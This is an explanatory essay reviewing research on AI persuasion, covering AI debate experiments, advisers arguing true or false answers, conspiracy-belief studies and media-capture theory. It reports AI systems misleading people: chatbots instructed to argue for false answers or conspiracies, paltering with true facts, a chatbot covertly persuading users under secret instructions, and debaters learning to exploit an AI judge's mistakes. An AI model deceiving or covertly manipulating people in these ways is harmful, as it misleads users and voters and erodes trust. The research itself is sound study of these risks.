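Another condition tested whether people had learned something general by having judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after, which is not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit seems to transfer, because these judges ended up about as accurate as those in the main condition. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is weak evidence for transfer.

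Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right, though they overestimated their accuracy. Those who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. When Carro and colleagues sorted the judges into groups and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent in the discussion groups.

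### Leaving the judging to an AI

A voter might have an AI assistant read both campaigns' messages and report who is right. Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent, no better than chance.

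Rahman and colleagues had found more encouraging results with AI judges instructed to answer as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debates, more than the human judges achieved.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in their AI judges' training data, and the commercial models scored between 85 and 93 per cent before reading any arguments. Such a judge has little to learn from a debate and can still be misled by a good argument for the wrong side.

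Conferring helped panels of AI judges only when the judges were different models. Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one, then put them on panels. Conferring raised the accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from several companies' models from 58 to 64 per cent, but slightly lowered that of panels made up of seven copies of one model. On the single-model panels, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong.

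### A monopoly persuader or an honest assistant

Whether two AIs are better than one in these experiments depends on which answer the single adviser argues for. The researchers assigned it the wrong answer about half the time, and Rahman and colleagues' results look very different when those sessions are separated from the rest.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
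| Two AIs arguing opposite answers | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| One AI arguing for the true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One AI arguing for the false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The single adviser is a fair model of a monopoly persuader. A campaign argues for its candidate whether or not the facts support its case, so an audience that hears only that campaign will sometimes hear a good case for a true claim and sometimes for a false one. An honest assistant instead tries to work out the answer before arguing for it.

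The table shows roughly how honest and competent an assistant has to be to leave people with more accurate answers than a debate does. If it argues for the true answer a fraction p of the time, and people respond to it as they did to the single adviser, their accuracy will be 84p + 37(1 − p) per cent, which exceeds 70 per cent when p is above about 0.7. The commercial models in Carro's experiment were well above that threshold when they answered alone, though on different questions.

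Compared with hearing a single AI adviser, hearing a debate lowers a listener's accuracy by about 14 points if the adviser would have argued for the truth, and raises it by about 33 if the adviser would have argued for a falsehood. A debate is therefore well worth having as protection against a campaign. But someone with a reliable assistant would end up worse informed if a second assistant always argued the opposite for the sake of balance. People often can't tell which kind of adviser they have.

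### Debaters who know more than the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The first experiments were disappointing, as Carro and colleagues recount. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The following year, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judges could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

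Akbir Khan and colleagues used this hidden-text arrangement in 2024. Their non-expert human judges got up to 88 per cent of answers right, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. On tasks where the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

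This suggests rival AI persuaders will help the public most when they can supply facts people lack. Few voters have read a 900-page bill, and two opposed chatbots given its full text could each point to the clauses the other leaves out. They may add much less to an argument about whether a familiar policy worked, where voters already know the main facts and disagree about how to weigh them.

Khan's result about persuasiveness suggests that, in the longer run, better persuaders on both sides could leave audiences better informed. Carro and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from 2026, in which debaters trained to persuade a weaker AI judge made it more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit its mistakes. Campaigns that train their chatbots on voters' reactions will have a strong incentive to keep whatever tricks win votes.

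### When the reply comes later

A debate judge hears the answer to each argument within minutes, but voters may wait weeks for one. Political scientists have studied this timing using *frames*, ways of presenting an issue that stress some considerations over others. For example, one side might present an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public safety.

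In *Counter-Framing Effects*, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe campaigns as contests in which each side tries to frame issues to its advantage and must also answer the other side's frames. Their earlier experiments, published in 2007, tested competing frames about the rally and a dispute over urban growth. When people saw two equally strong opposing frames together, the effects tended to offset each other. The quality of a frame also mattered more than how often people saw it, which is mildly reassuring given that campaigns can use AI to repeat a message thousands of times.

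When opposing AI arguments offset each other, people end up with roughly the opinion they would have had if nobody had tried to persuade them. This is a weaker result than the one in the debate experiments, because it protects people from being steered but doesn't teach them anything, and the opinion they are left with may be badly informed.

Even that protection weakens when the frames arrive at different times. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. *Counter-Framing Effects* adds that people motivated to form a strong opinion early tend to defend it against the other side's reply, so the best time to reply depends on the audience. A chatbot can therefore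 gain an advantage by texting inattentive voters on the eve of an election or by reaching attentive voters first, whether or not what it says is true.

### How a market differs from a debate

Debate experiments differ most from real life in that researchers make sure participants hear both sides. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) identifies getting the target audience to talk to a chatbot at all as the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Campaigns' texting bots, for example, get few replies.

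A chatbot that hides its persuasion inside ordinary assistance may get few chances to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. After a four-week settling-in period, researchers switched some of them for eight weeks to a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Suitable conversations rarely arose, so the chatbot had little effect. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study was highly effective.

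So most people may hear neither AI persuader, and those who hear one may never hear the other. Rahman's figures show roughly how much that matters. Judges were right about 62 per cent of the time before they heard any AI, 70 per cent after a debate, 84 per cent after hearing only the right side and 37 per cent after hearing only the wrong side. Suppose a fifth of voters hear both sides of a factual question. Of the rest, 70 per cent hear only the wrong side, because it has more money, and 30 per cent hear only the right side. Average accuracy is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × (0.3 × 84 + 0.7 × 37), or about 55 per cent. That is well below the judges' accuracy before they heard any AI, so these voters end up worse informed even though the two sides compete.

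Few experiments vary how much people hear from each side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with chatbots that held opinions. When the chatbots always disagreed with the participant, 59 per cent of participants changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent when the chatbots' views were balanced and 33 per cent when the chatbots reinforced the participant's view. Only the difference between constant disagreement and balance was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people. The study suggests that the mix of views people hear affects whether they change their minds, but it didn't measure whether they ended up better informed.

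The judges in the debate experiments also could not walk away from a debater they disliked. Experiments that let people choose freely among rival AIs seem rare, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes the effects of offering users different chatbot personas as understudied. It cites a finding that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. That might make people more willing to hear the other side, but it would help a misleading chatbot just as much.

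Debaters in the experiments also have equal time and skill, since both are copies of the same model with the same number of turns. Campaigns have different budgets and may not have equally good AI. AI was more persuasive than skilled people in the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), so a side that relies on human canvassers might lose to a side with a good chatbot even when the canvassers are right.

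The contest may not have been quite equal in the laboratory either. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to defend their assigned answers, because developers train these models to be truthful and both might otherwise have converged on the same answer. They also cite an earlier finding that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for a position the model already favours. Both tendencies probably gave the true side some advantage, which a persuader who trains its own model could remove.

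Finally, every one of these debates has a true answer, and one of the AIs defends it. A market doesn't guarantee either condition. Many political questions depend partly on values and have no correct answer to check against. Even when there is a true answer, rivals can share a bias that keeps them all from defending it, like drug companies that all profit from prescriptions. Rahman's and Carro's judges also only had to pick a winner. On some political questions, each side may say only true things but leave out different facts, so the listener has to combine what both have said.

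## Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones

Debaters in a laboratory have equal time and skill, but competing campaigns rarely do. If people find true arguments more convincing than false ones, the side that is right can win even when it sends fewer messages. Otherwise, the side with more money, reach or skill wins, whether or not it is right.

Suppose two campaigns text the same voters about a true claim. The voters start 50 per cent confident in it, and each message against it lowers their confidence by 2 points. The table shows their final confidence if each message in favour raises it by 2 points, and if each raises it by 3.

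| Messages for and against the claim | True messages worth 2 points | True messages worth 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 5 against | 50% | 55% |
| 5 for, 7 against | 46% | 51% |
| 5 for, 10 against | 40% | 45% |

If one true message persuades as much as one and a half false ones, false messages prevail only when they outnumber true ones by more than one and a half to one. Real messages lose force with repetition, so the threshold would not be this exact. But the size of the true messages' advantage clearly matters as much as whether they have one.

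### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat with a persuader. Researchers compared them with people who had chatted about something neutral.

Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 amateurs by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points on issues they had chosen and researched for about eight hours. AI shifted it by 13 to 14 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points.

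The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims lowered that figure to 75 per cent.

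The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

AI is therefore a strong persuader, at least of people who are paid to have a conversation with it. But these experiments cannot show whether it is easier to argue for a true conclusion, because that requires questions with a right answer, and a policy proposal isn't true or false.

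### What changes a conspiracy believer's mind

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they accepted it, and then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell substantially, which surprised researchers who had thought such people were largely immune to evidence.

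In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time to find out why this worked. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants, who began about 81 per cent confident in a theory they had named themselves. The table gives results from the first experiment.

| Change to the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
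| AI told to be brief, which halved its replies | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only removing facts clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which had little effect. In the second experiment, the full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the person's reasons kept about 79 per cent of the effect, so most of it did not depend on back-and-forth.

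The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so rapport or a neutral tone may still contribute a little. This limit also explains an apparent conflict with the research on debaters. Brevity cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 here with no visible loss of persuasiveness, while in the contest with debaters, a much larger cut, from 37 claims to 12, made the AI about 4 points less persuasive. If persuasiveness depends on proportional changes in the number of claims, as the debater results suggest, going from 26 to 18 should reduce it by only about 1.5 points, too little for this experiment to detect.

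These results show that people respond to evidence, including people with a reputation for ignoring it. But the AI in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the results do not show that the evidence has to be real. Someone persuaded by specific, relevant facts may be persuaded just as much by convincing false claims.

### The same method in reverse

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* tested that possibility with 2,724 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. Participants talked to a version with its safeguards removed, the standard version, or the standard version instructed to use only accurate information. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale and the average accuracy of the AI's claims, as rated by another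 AI with web access.

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall when arguing against | Rise when arguing for | Accuracy, against and for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.7 | 79 and 70 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 89 and 77 |
| Told to use only accurate information | 11.2 | 4.8 | 91 and 90 |

In the first two versions, the AI spread conspiracy beliefs about as well as it reduced them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may refuse more often. Participants who were misled rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard the truth, and their trust in AI rose more. The only sign that true arguments had an advantage was in the largest changes of belief. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, and for 8 per cent of those who heard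 the case for one.

The instruction to be accurate gave the truth an advantage of more than two to one. This was partly because the AI did not really promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often abandoned it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. But the instruction also weakened the AI's case when it did argue for the theory, which suggests that a false conclusion is harder to support with accurate claims.

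Though it is harder, a persuader can still mislead people with true statements, a practice called *paltering*. For example, an AI arguing that the moon landings were faked can dwell on odd-looking photographs and leave out the explanation. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points, depending on the version. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may find no errors.

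Truth had a substantial advantage when both sides had to stick to accurate claims. But whoever runs the chatbot writes its instructions, and a campaign with a weak case has little reason to require accuracy.

### When people know something already

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, where the truth is easier to establish. Participants earned money for right answers. A persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

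People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised this by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction.

Truthful persuasion worked better than deception when measured against the number of answers each could change. These figures make lies look at least as persuasive because most people would have answered correctly without help, which left a truthful persuader few errors to correct and a deceptive one many right answers to attack. Claude eliminated about 41 per cent of the errors when it was truthful and about 22 per cent of the right answers when it was deceptive. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a single adviser had a similar advantage when it argued for the truth.

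The advantage of truthful arguments still didn't leave people better informed overall. Each participant met truthful and deceptive arguments in roughly equal numbers, and those paired with Claude averaged about 69 per cent, almost the same as people who worked alone. When people are mostly right to begin with, equal amounts of true and false persuasion can easily cancel out or do slight harm, even if each true argument is more effective.

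*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* offers a likely explanation for why truth had an edge in the quiz but none with conspiracy theories. In four experiments, people answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed some of them with an adviser and answered again. Across all the conversations that allow a fair comparison, AI persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71 per cent when it argued for the false one. The gap depended heavily on how confident people had been at the start. The estimated advantage of truth was about 1 point for someone who started out 50 per cent confident and about 17 points for someone who started out 90 per cent confident.

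Confidence made people harder to persuade almost only when they were right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the AI's estimated success in persuading them to abandon the right answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent. People who were wrong were about as easy to persuade when they were sure as when they were not. Confidence based on real knowledge seems to help people spot the flaw in a false argument, while misplaced confidence gives them little basis for a rebuttal. The conspiracy experiment recruited only people who were unsure, so it tested the group in which true arguments should have the least advantage.

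Unfortunately, that group matters most to persuaders. Participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their first answers, and 45 per cent of those were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they don't know.

Truth's edge may also shrink as AI improves. In the last experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 per cent, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the human and AI gaps could easily be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that truth has less of an edge with AI. Part of truth's advantage in the earlier experiments arose because AI advisers sometimes abandoned the false answer they were arguing for. Over all four experiments, they gave up in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for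 a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. AI advisers, like AI debaters, may also be more persuasive when they argue for an answer the model already favours, which here was the true one.

### More claims, less accuracy

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that persuaders who want to win have a reason to be careless with facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

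The study compared eight ways of instructing the models. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than 1 point.

Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its claims were about 13 points less likely to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that if every choice were made to maximise persuasion, the AI would shift opinions by 15.9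 points and nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. They checked claims with an AI that could search the web, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which uses the same procedure, notes that scores from different studies may also differ because the information available online changes.

Listeners can hear more true claims even when a smaller share of the claims is accurate. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Going by the averages, that instruction roughly doubled the number of true claims listeners heard and about quadrupled the number of false ones. Whether this leaves listeners better informed depends on whether they can tell the true claims from the false ones.

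People apparently cannot tell when a persuader's claims are false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (0.05). They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones, and true and false claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

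Little evidence suggests that being false makes a claim more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across their other conditions, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones after accounting for the total number of claims. False claims seem to persuade because they look like evidence, and the AI probably produces more of them when it has to supply facts faster than it can find good ones.

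Competing persuaders have an incentive to keep inaccurate claims in their arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a chatbot that makes 25 claims, of which 62 per cent are accurate, would lose nearly 3 points by dropping the inaccurate ones. An honest campaign could replace them with true claims, but that takes more work, and a rival that keeps its inaccurate claims gains just as much without the extra work.

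Persuasion doesn't always come at the expense of accuracy, however. One form of extra training made models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the contest with human experts, some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. Developers can therefore build persuasive models that are also fairly accurate, but listeners' reactions alone give them little reason to do so.

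### When people can check

Feedback on whether an AI adviser was right makes a large difference to how well it persuades people later. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an AI adviser was either right in four conversations in a row or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record talked 67 per cent of them out of their answer, and the one with the bad record 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw proof of mistakes.

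Without feedback, people often resisted false claims but trusted the adviser just as much the next time. Liu and colleagues found more evidence of learning. Over their ten-question quiz, Claude's success in persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers barely changed. People who had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it were also less likely to follow its advice afterwards. People can evidently use the answers they know to test an adviser, though not always well. Even participants who received feedback couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them.

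This favours truth on questions that settle themselves quickly, such as whether a software fix works, but not on most questions of policy.

Correction also works, at least in good conditions. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Among participants who had talked to the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief then dropped by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. So false beliefs from AI aren't especially hard to correct. But the correction came immediately, with an admission of deception, from an AI that had access to what the first had said. A rival campaign's chatbot would usually have none of these advantages.

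### What lasts

Persuasion about policies fades considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The reduction in conspiracy beliefs has lasted better than the change in policy opinions. Costello and colleagues report that the effect in their 2024 study persisted without substantial change for two months. This doesn't show that true beliefs outlast false ones, because factual beliefs and policy opinions may fade at different rates for other reasons. A direct test would leave people with a false belief and measure whether it lasts as long as a true one. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers rightly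 corrected people the same day they misled them, so those experiments don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

If false beliefs fade faster than true ones, truth has an advantage that same-day measurements miss. If both fade at the same rate, the advantage goes to whichever side has the resources to keep the conversation going.

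## What happens when a monopoly on persuasion ends

The side with the most resources is often a government, which can not only out-talk its critics but also pay or frighten them into silence. *Capture* is control of a nominally independent source of information by a government or another interested party. The best-known argument that competition protects the public from capture depends on the cost of silencing critics.

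### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, analyse a politician who wants to bury a damaging story that every news outlet already has. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's simplified version, silence is worth V to the politician. The outlets that print the story share R in sales and advertising equally, and if any outlet prints it, everybody finds out. The politician makes each of the N outlets an offer for its silence, and they all decide simultaneously whether to accept.

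If one outlet refuses the government's offer while the others accept, it is the only one to publish the story and earns all of R. The government therefore has to offer every outlet at least R, as though each were a monopolist. This costs at least NR in total, so the government will pay only if V is at least NR.

Suppose silence is worth 10 to the government, and a story is worth 3 in total to the outlets that publish it. The government must pay each outlet 3 to stay silent, because an outlet that published alone would earn the full 3. Three outlets cost 9, so the government buys them all. Four would cost 12, and buying only three of them would be useless because the fourth would tell everyone, so the government buys none and the story comes out. The four outlets then earn only 0.75 each from it, although silencing them would have cost 3 each.

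These outlets are identical, but real ones differ, which also helps. Suppose a government threatens to stop taking calls from anyone who runs a story, and each outlet has a 10 per cent chance of caring more about the story than about the calls. A single outlet will probably keep quiet, but if ten outlets decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one runs the story.

Besley and Prat also consider how hard it is to deliver the bribe. Favours to an owner's other businesses are often easier than cash. Until 2003, for instance, the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and the government could reward it by limiting car imports from Asia. If a favour costs the government half of what it is worth to the owner, silencing an outlet in the example costs 1.5 instead of 3, and the government can afford six outlets. If the favour costs twice what it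 is worth to the owner, the government can afford only one. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest to influence, unless their governance protects them as the BBC's does, and private outlets with many shareholders to be the most expensive.

Counting outlets can be misleading because they don't all have the same information. When outlets in the model choose how much to spend on reporting, the result is a few good newsrooms and many weak ones. So many outlets learn of an easily spotted scandal that burying it costs too much. But if a scandal takes months to investigate, only three newsrooms may learn of it, and the government in the example can still buy those three, even if a hundred other outlets exist.

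Data from 88 countries fit the theory loosely. Where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere, and corruption was higher. The same pattern appeared where a few newspapers dominated the market. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and warn against treating it as causal. Causation could also run the other way, since a leader who stays in office for decades has more time to take over the newspapers.

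### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the researcher Daniel Ellsberg gave the *New York Times* an internal government study of the Vietnam War, and the paper began publishing parts of it. The Nixon administration won a court order to stop publication. Ellsberg then offered the documents to the three major television networks, which all refused, presumably because they feared legal action too. The *Washington Post* accepted them and continued the coverage. The government sued both papers, but the Supreme Court upheld their right to publish.

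Gentzkow and Shapiro find both parts of the model's logic in this episode. The government's lawyer conceded in court that once something was public, trying to stop others from printing it "becomes futile". Silencing the *Times* also made the documents more valuable to the *Post*, which until then had been rewriting the *Times*'s articles and crediting it. The *Post*'s publisher, Katharine Graham, later called the story "the graduation of the Post into the highest ranks."

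It was a close call, though. A court order had silenced one outlet and three more had stayed silent out of caution, so the outcome depended on the fifth. It also depended on a court willing to rule against the president.

### Cheaper ways to silence a crowd

The administration had used threats rather than bribes, and a threat that works costs the government nothing. Suppose the government in the example can fine any outlet 4 for printing the story. No outlet will risk a fine of 4 to earn 3, so they all stay quiet and the government never collects a fine. This works however many outlets there are. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that the result holds only under some assumptions, and one obvious requirement is that the outlets believe the threat.

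Some threats even work better against many outlets than against a few. A government might punish one newspaper by giving all its valuable news to the others. This fails if the others refuse the news, which a handful of papers could perhaps agree to do but fifty probably couldn't. Nixon tried something like this in 1970, ordering his staff to shun the *Post* and keep favouring its competitors. Two years later, after the first Watergate stories, he predicted to aides that the *Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. More than 30 Florida stations came up for renewal in the next round, and the only two challenged belonged to the *Post*. Gentzkow and Shapiro add that no direct evidence connects Nixon to those challenges.

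Shared ownership removes the protection. If one company owned all four outlets in the example, it could sell the story only once, so buying its silence would cost 3 instead of 12. A shared regulator makes threats easier because it has power over every outlet.

Besley and Prat also assume that outlets can print only what they can verify, so a new outlet can add true stories to what the public knows but not false ones. This assumption rules out the most dangerous kind of entrant, one that spreads falsehoods, and such entrants have done terrible harm in the past.

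### Russia in 1999 and Germany in 1933

Whether a place can receive a station often depends on hills and transmitter sites rather than its residents' politics. Researchers can therefore compare similar places with and without a signal.

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) measures the effect of access to NTV on Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Its availability lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the major opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

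These are large effects for a single channel. They show that state television had been increasing the government's vote, or at least that its influence depended on having no competitor. They don't show that NTV's viewers were better informed, because votes don't measure knowledge. NTV was independent of the government but not of its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, who had political interests of his own. The channel is better seen as a second persuader than as a neutral source, which makes it a fair test of the theory that opposed persuaders restrain each other. The comparison depends on the places with and without a signal being alike once the researchers had adjusted for measurable differences.

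Germany's radio monopoly changed hands in 1933 but didn't end. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio under the Weimar Republic and then under Hitler. While the republic's government broadcast political news in its own favour, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio supported the Nazis in the campaign for the last competitive election, in March, and their popularity grew faster in those areas.

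After the Nazis established their dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that this propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Even with no opponents on the air, the Nazis could not persuade every audience.

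The German case shows the risk of relying on a single trusted source, even if it is used well at first. The Weimar Republic's radio broadcasts seem to have slowed the Nazis, but the republic had also built radio into a political instrument that the Nazis could seize.

### West German television in the East

During the Cold War, many scholars and policymakers expected Western broadcasts to undermine communist governments, and East Germany seemed the ideal case. Most East Germans could watch West German television in their own language. These broadcasts were more popular than East German television and covered East German politics extensively.

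Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television made East Germans more supportive of their communist government. They used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. Distance from Western transmitters and the terrain made reception poor in the district of Dresden, so 64 per cent of respondents there never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other districts.

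People who chose to watch may have differed politically from those who didn't, so the direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers, which shows almost no difference in support, is weak evidence of the effect of watching. Kern and Hainmueller instead compared Dresden with the other districts and divided the gap in support by the gap in viewing. This gives the effect on the roughly 62 per cent of the sample who watched only if they had a signal. Access raised their agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by 11 to 15 per cent of its average level.

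One possible reason is that news about crime and unemployment in the West made communism look better. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is much better evidence for a second explanation, that Western television supplied entertainment that was scarce in East Germany. Viewers were clearly more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country and the government's own archives also support this explanation.

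Party officials had approved the survey's questions, and young people may have hidden their real opinions even though they put unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn. Hiding opinions would distort the result only if people in Dresden did it more or less than people elsewhere. A bigger worry is that the comparison depends on one district. Dresden resembled the others in living standards and in its vote in 1946, before West German television existed, but it may have differed in some way that nobody measured.

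The communist government fell less than a year later, but in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that Western television played an important role in mobilising the protests of 1989. Neither study shows whether viewers knew more. They may well have had a more accurate picture of both Germanys and still been more content at home.

### Free access that few people used

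*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that did measure knowledge. The experiment gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. The paper's 2018 draft describes 1,800 students, while Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, counts about 1,400.

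Access alone had hardly any effect. Nearly half of the students who got the tools never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Price had not been much of an obstacle before the experiment, since such tools were free or cost up to $25 a month.

Some students also received four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers spend 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's website, according to Stanford SCCEI. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23 per cent of those newly exposed to the uncensored internet paid to keep their access at the end. Fear of punishment therefore can't have been the main obstacle. Chen and Yang conclude that students had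 underestimated the value of the blocked news because they had never had a reason to try it.

What they read made them 42 per cent more likely to know about protests such as those in Hong Kong in 2014. It also lowered their trust in their government and made their economic forecasts, which earned a reward if accurate, more pessimistic.

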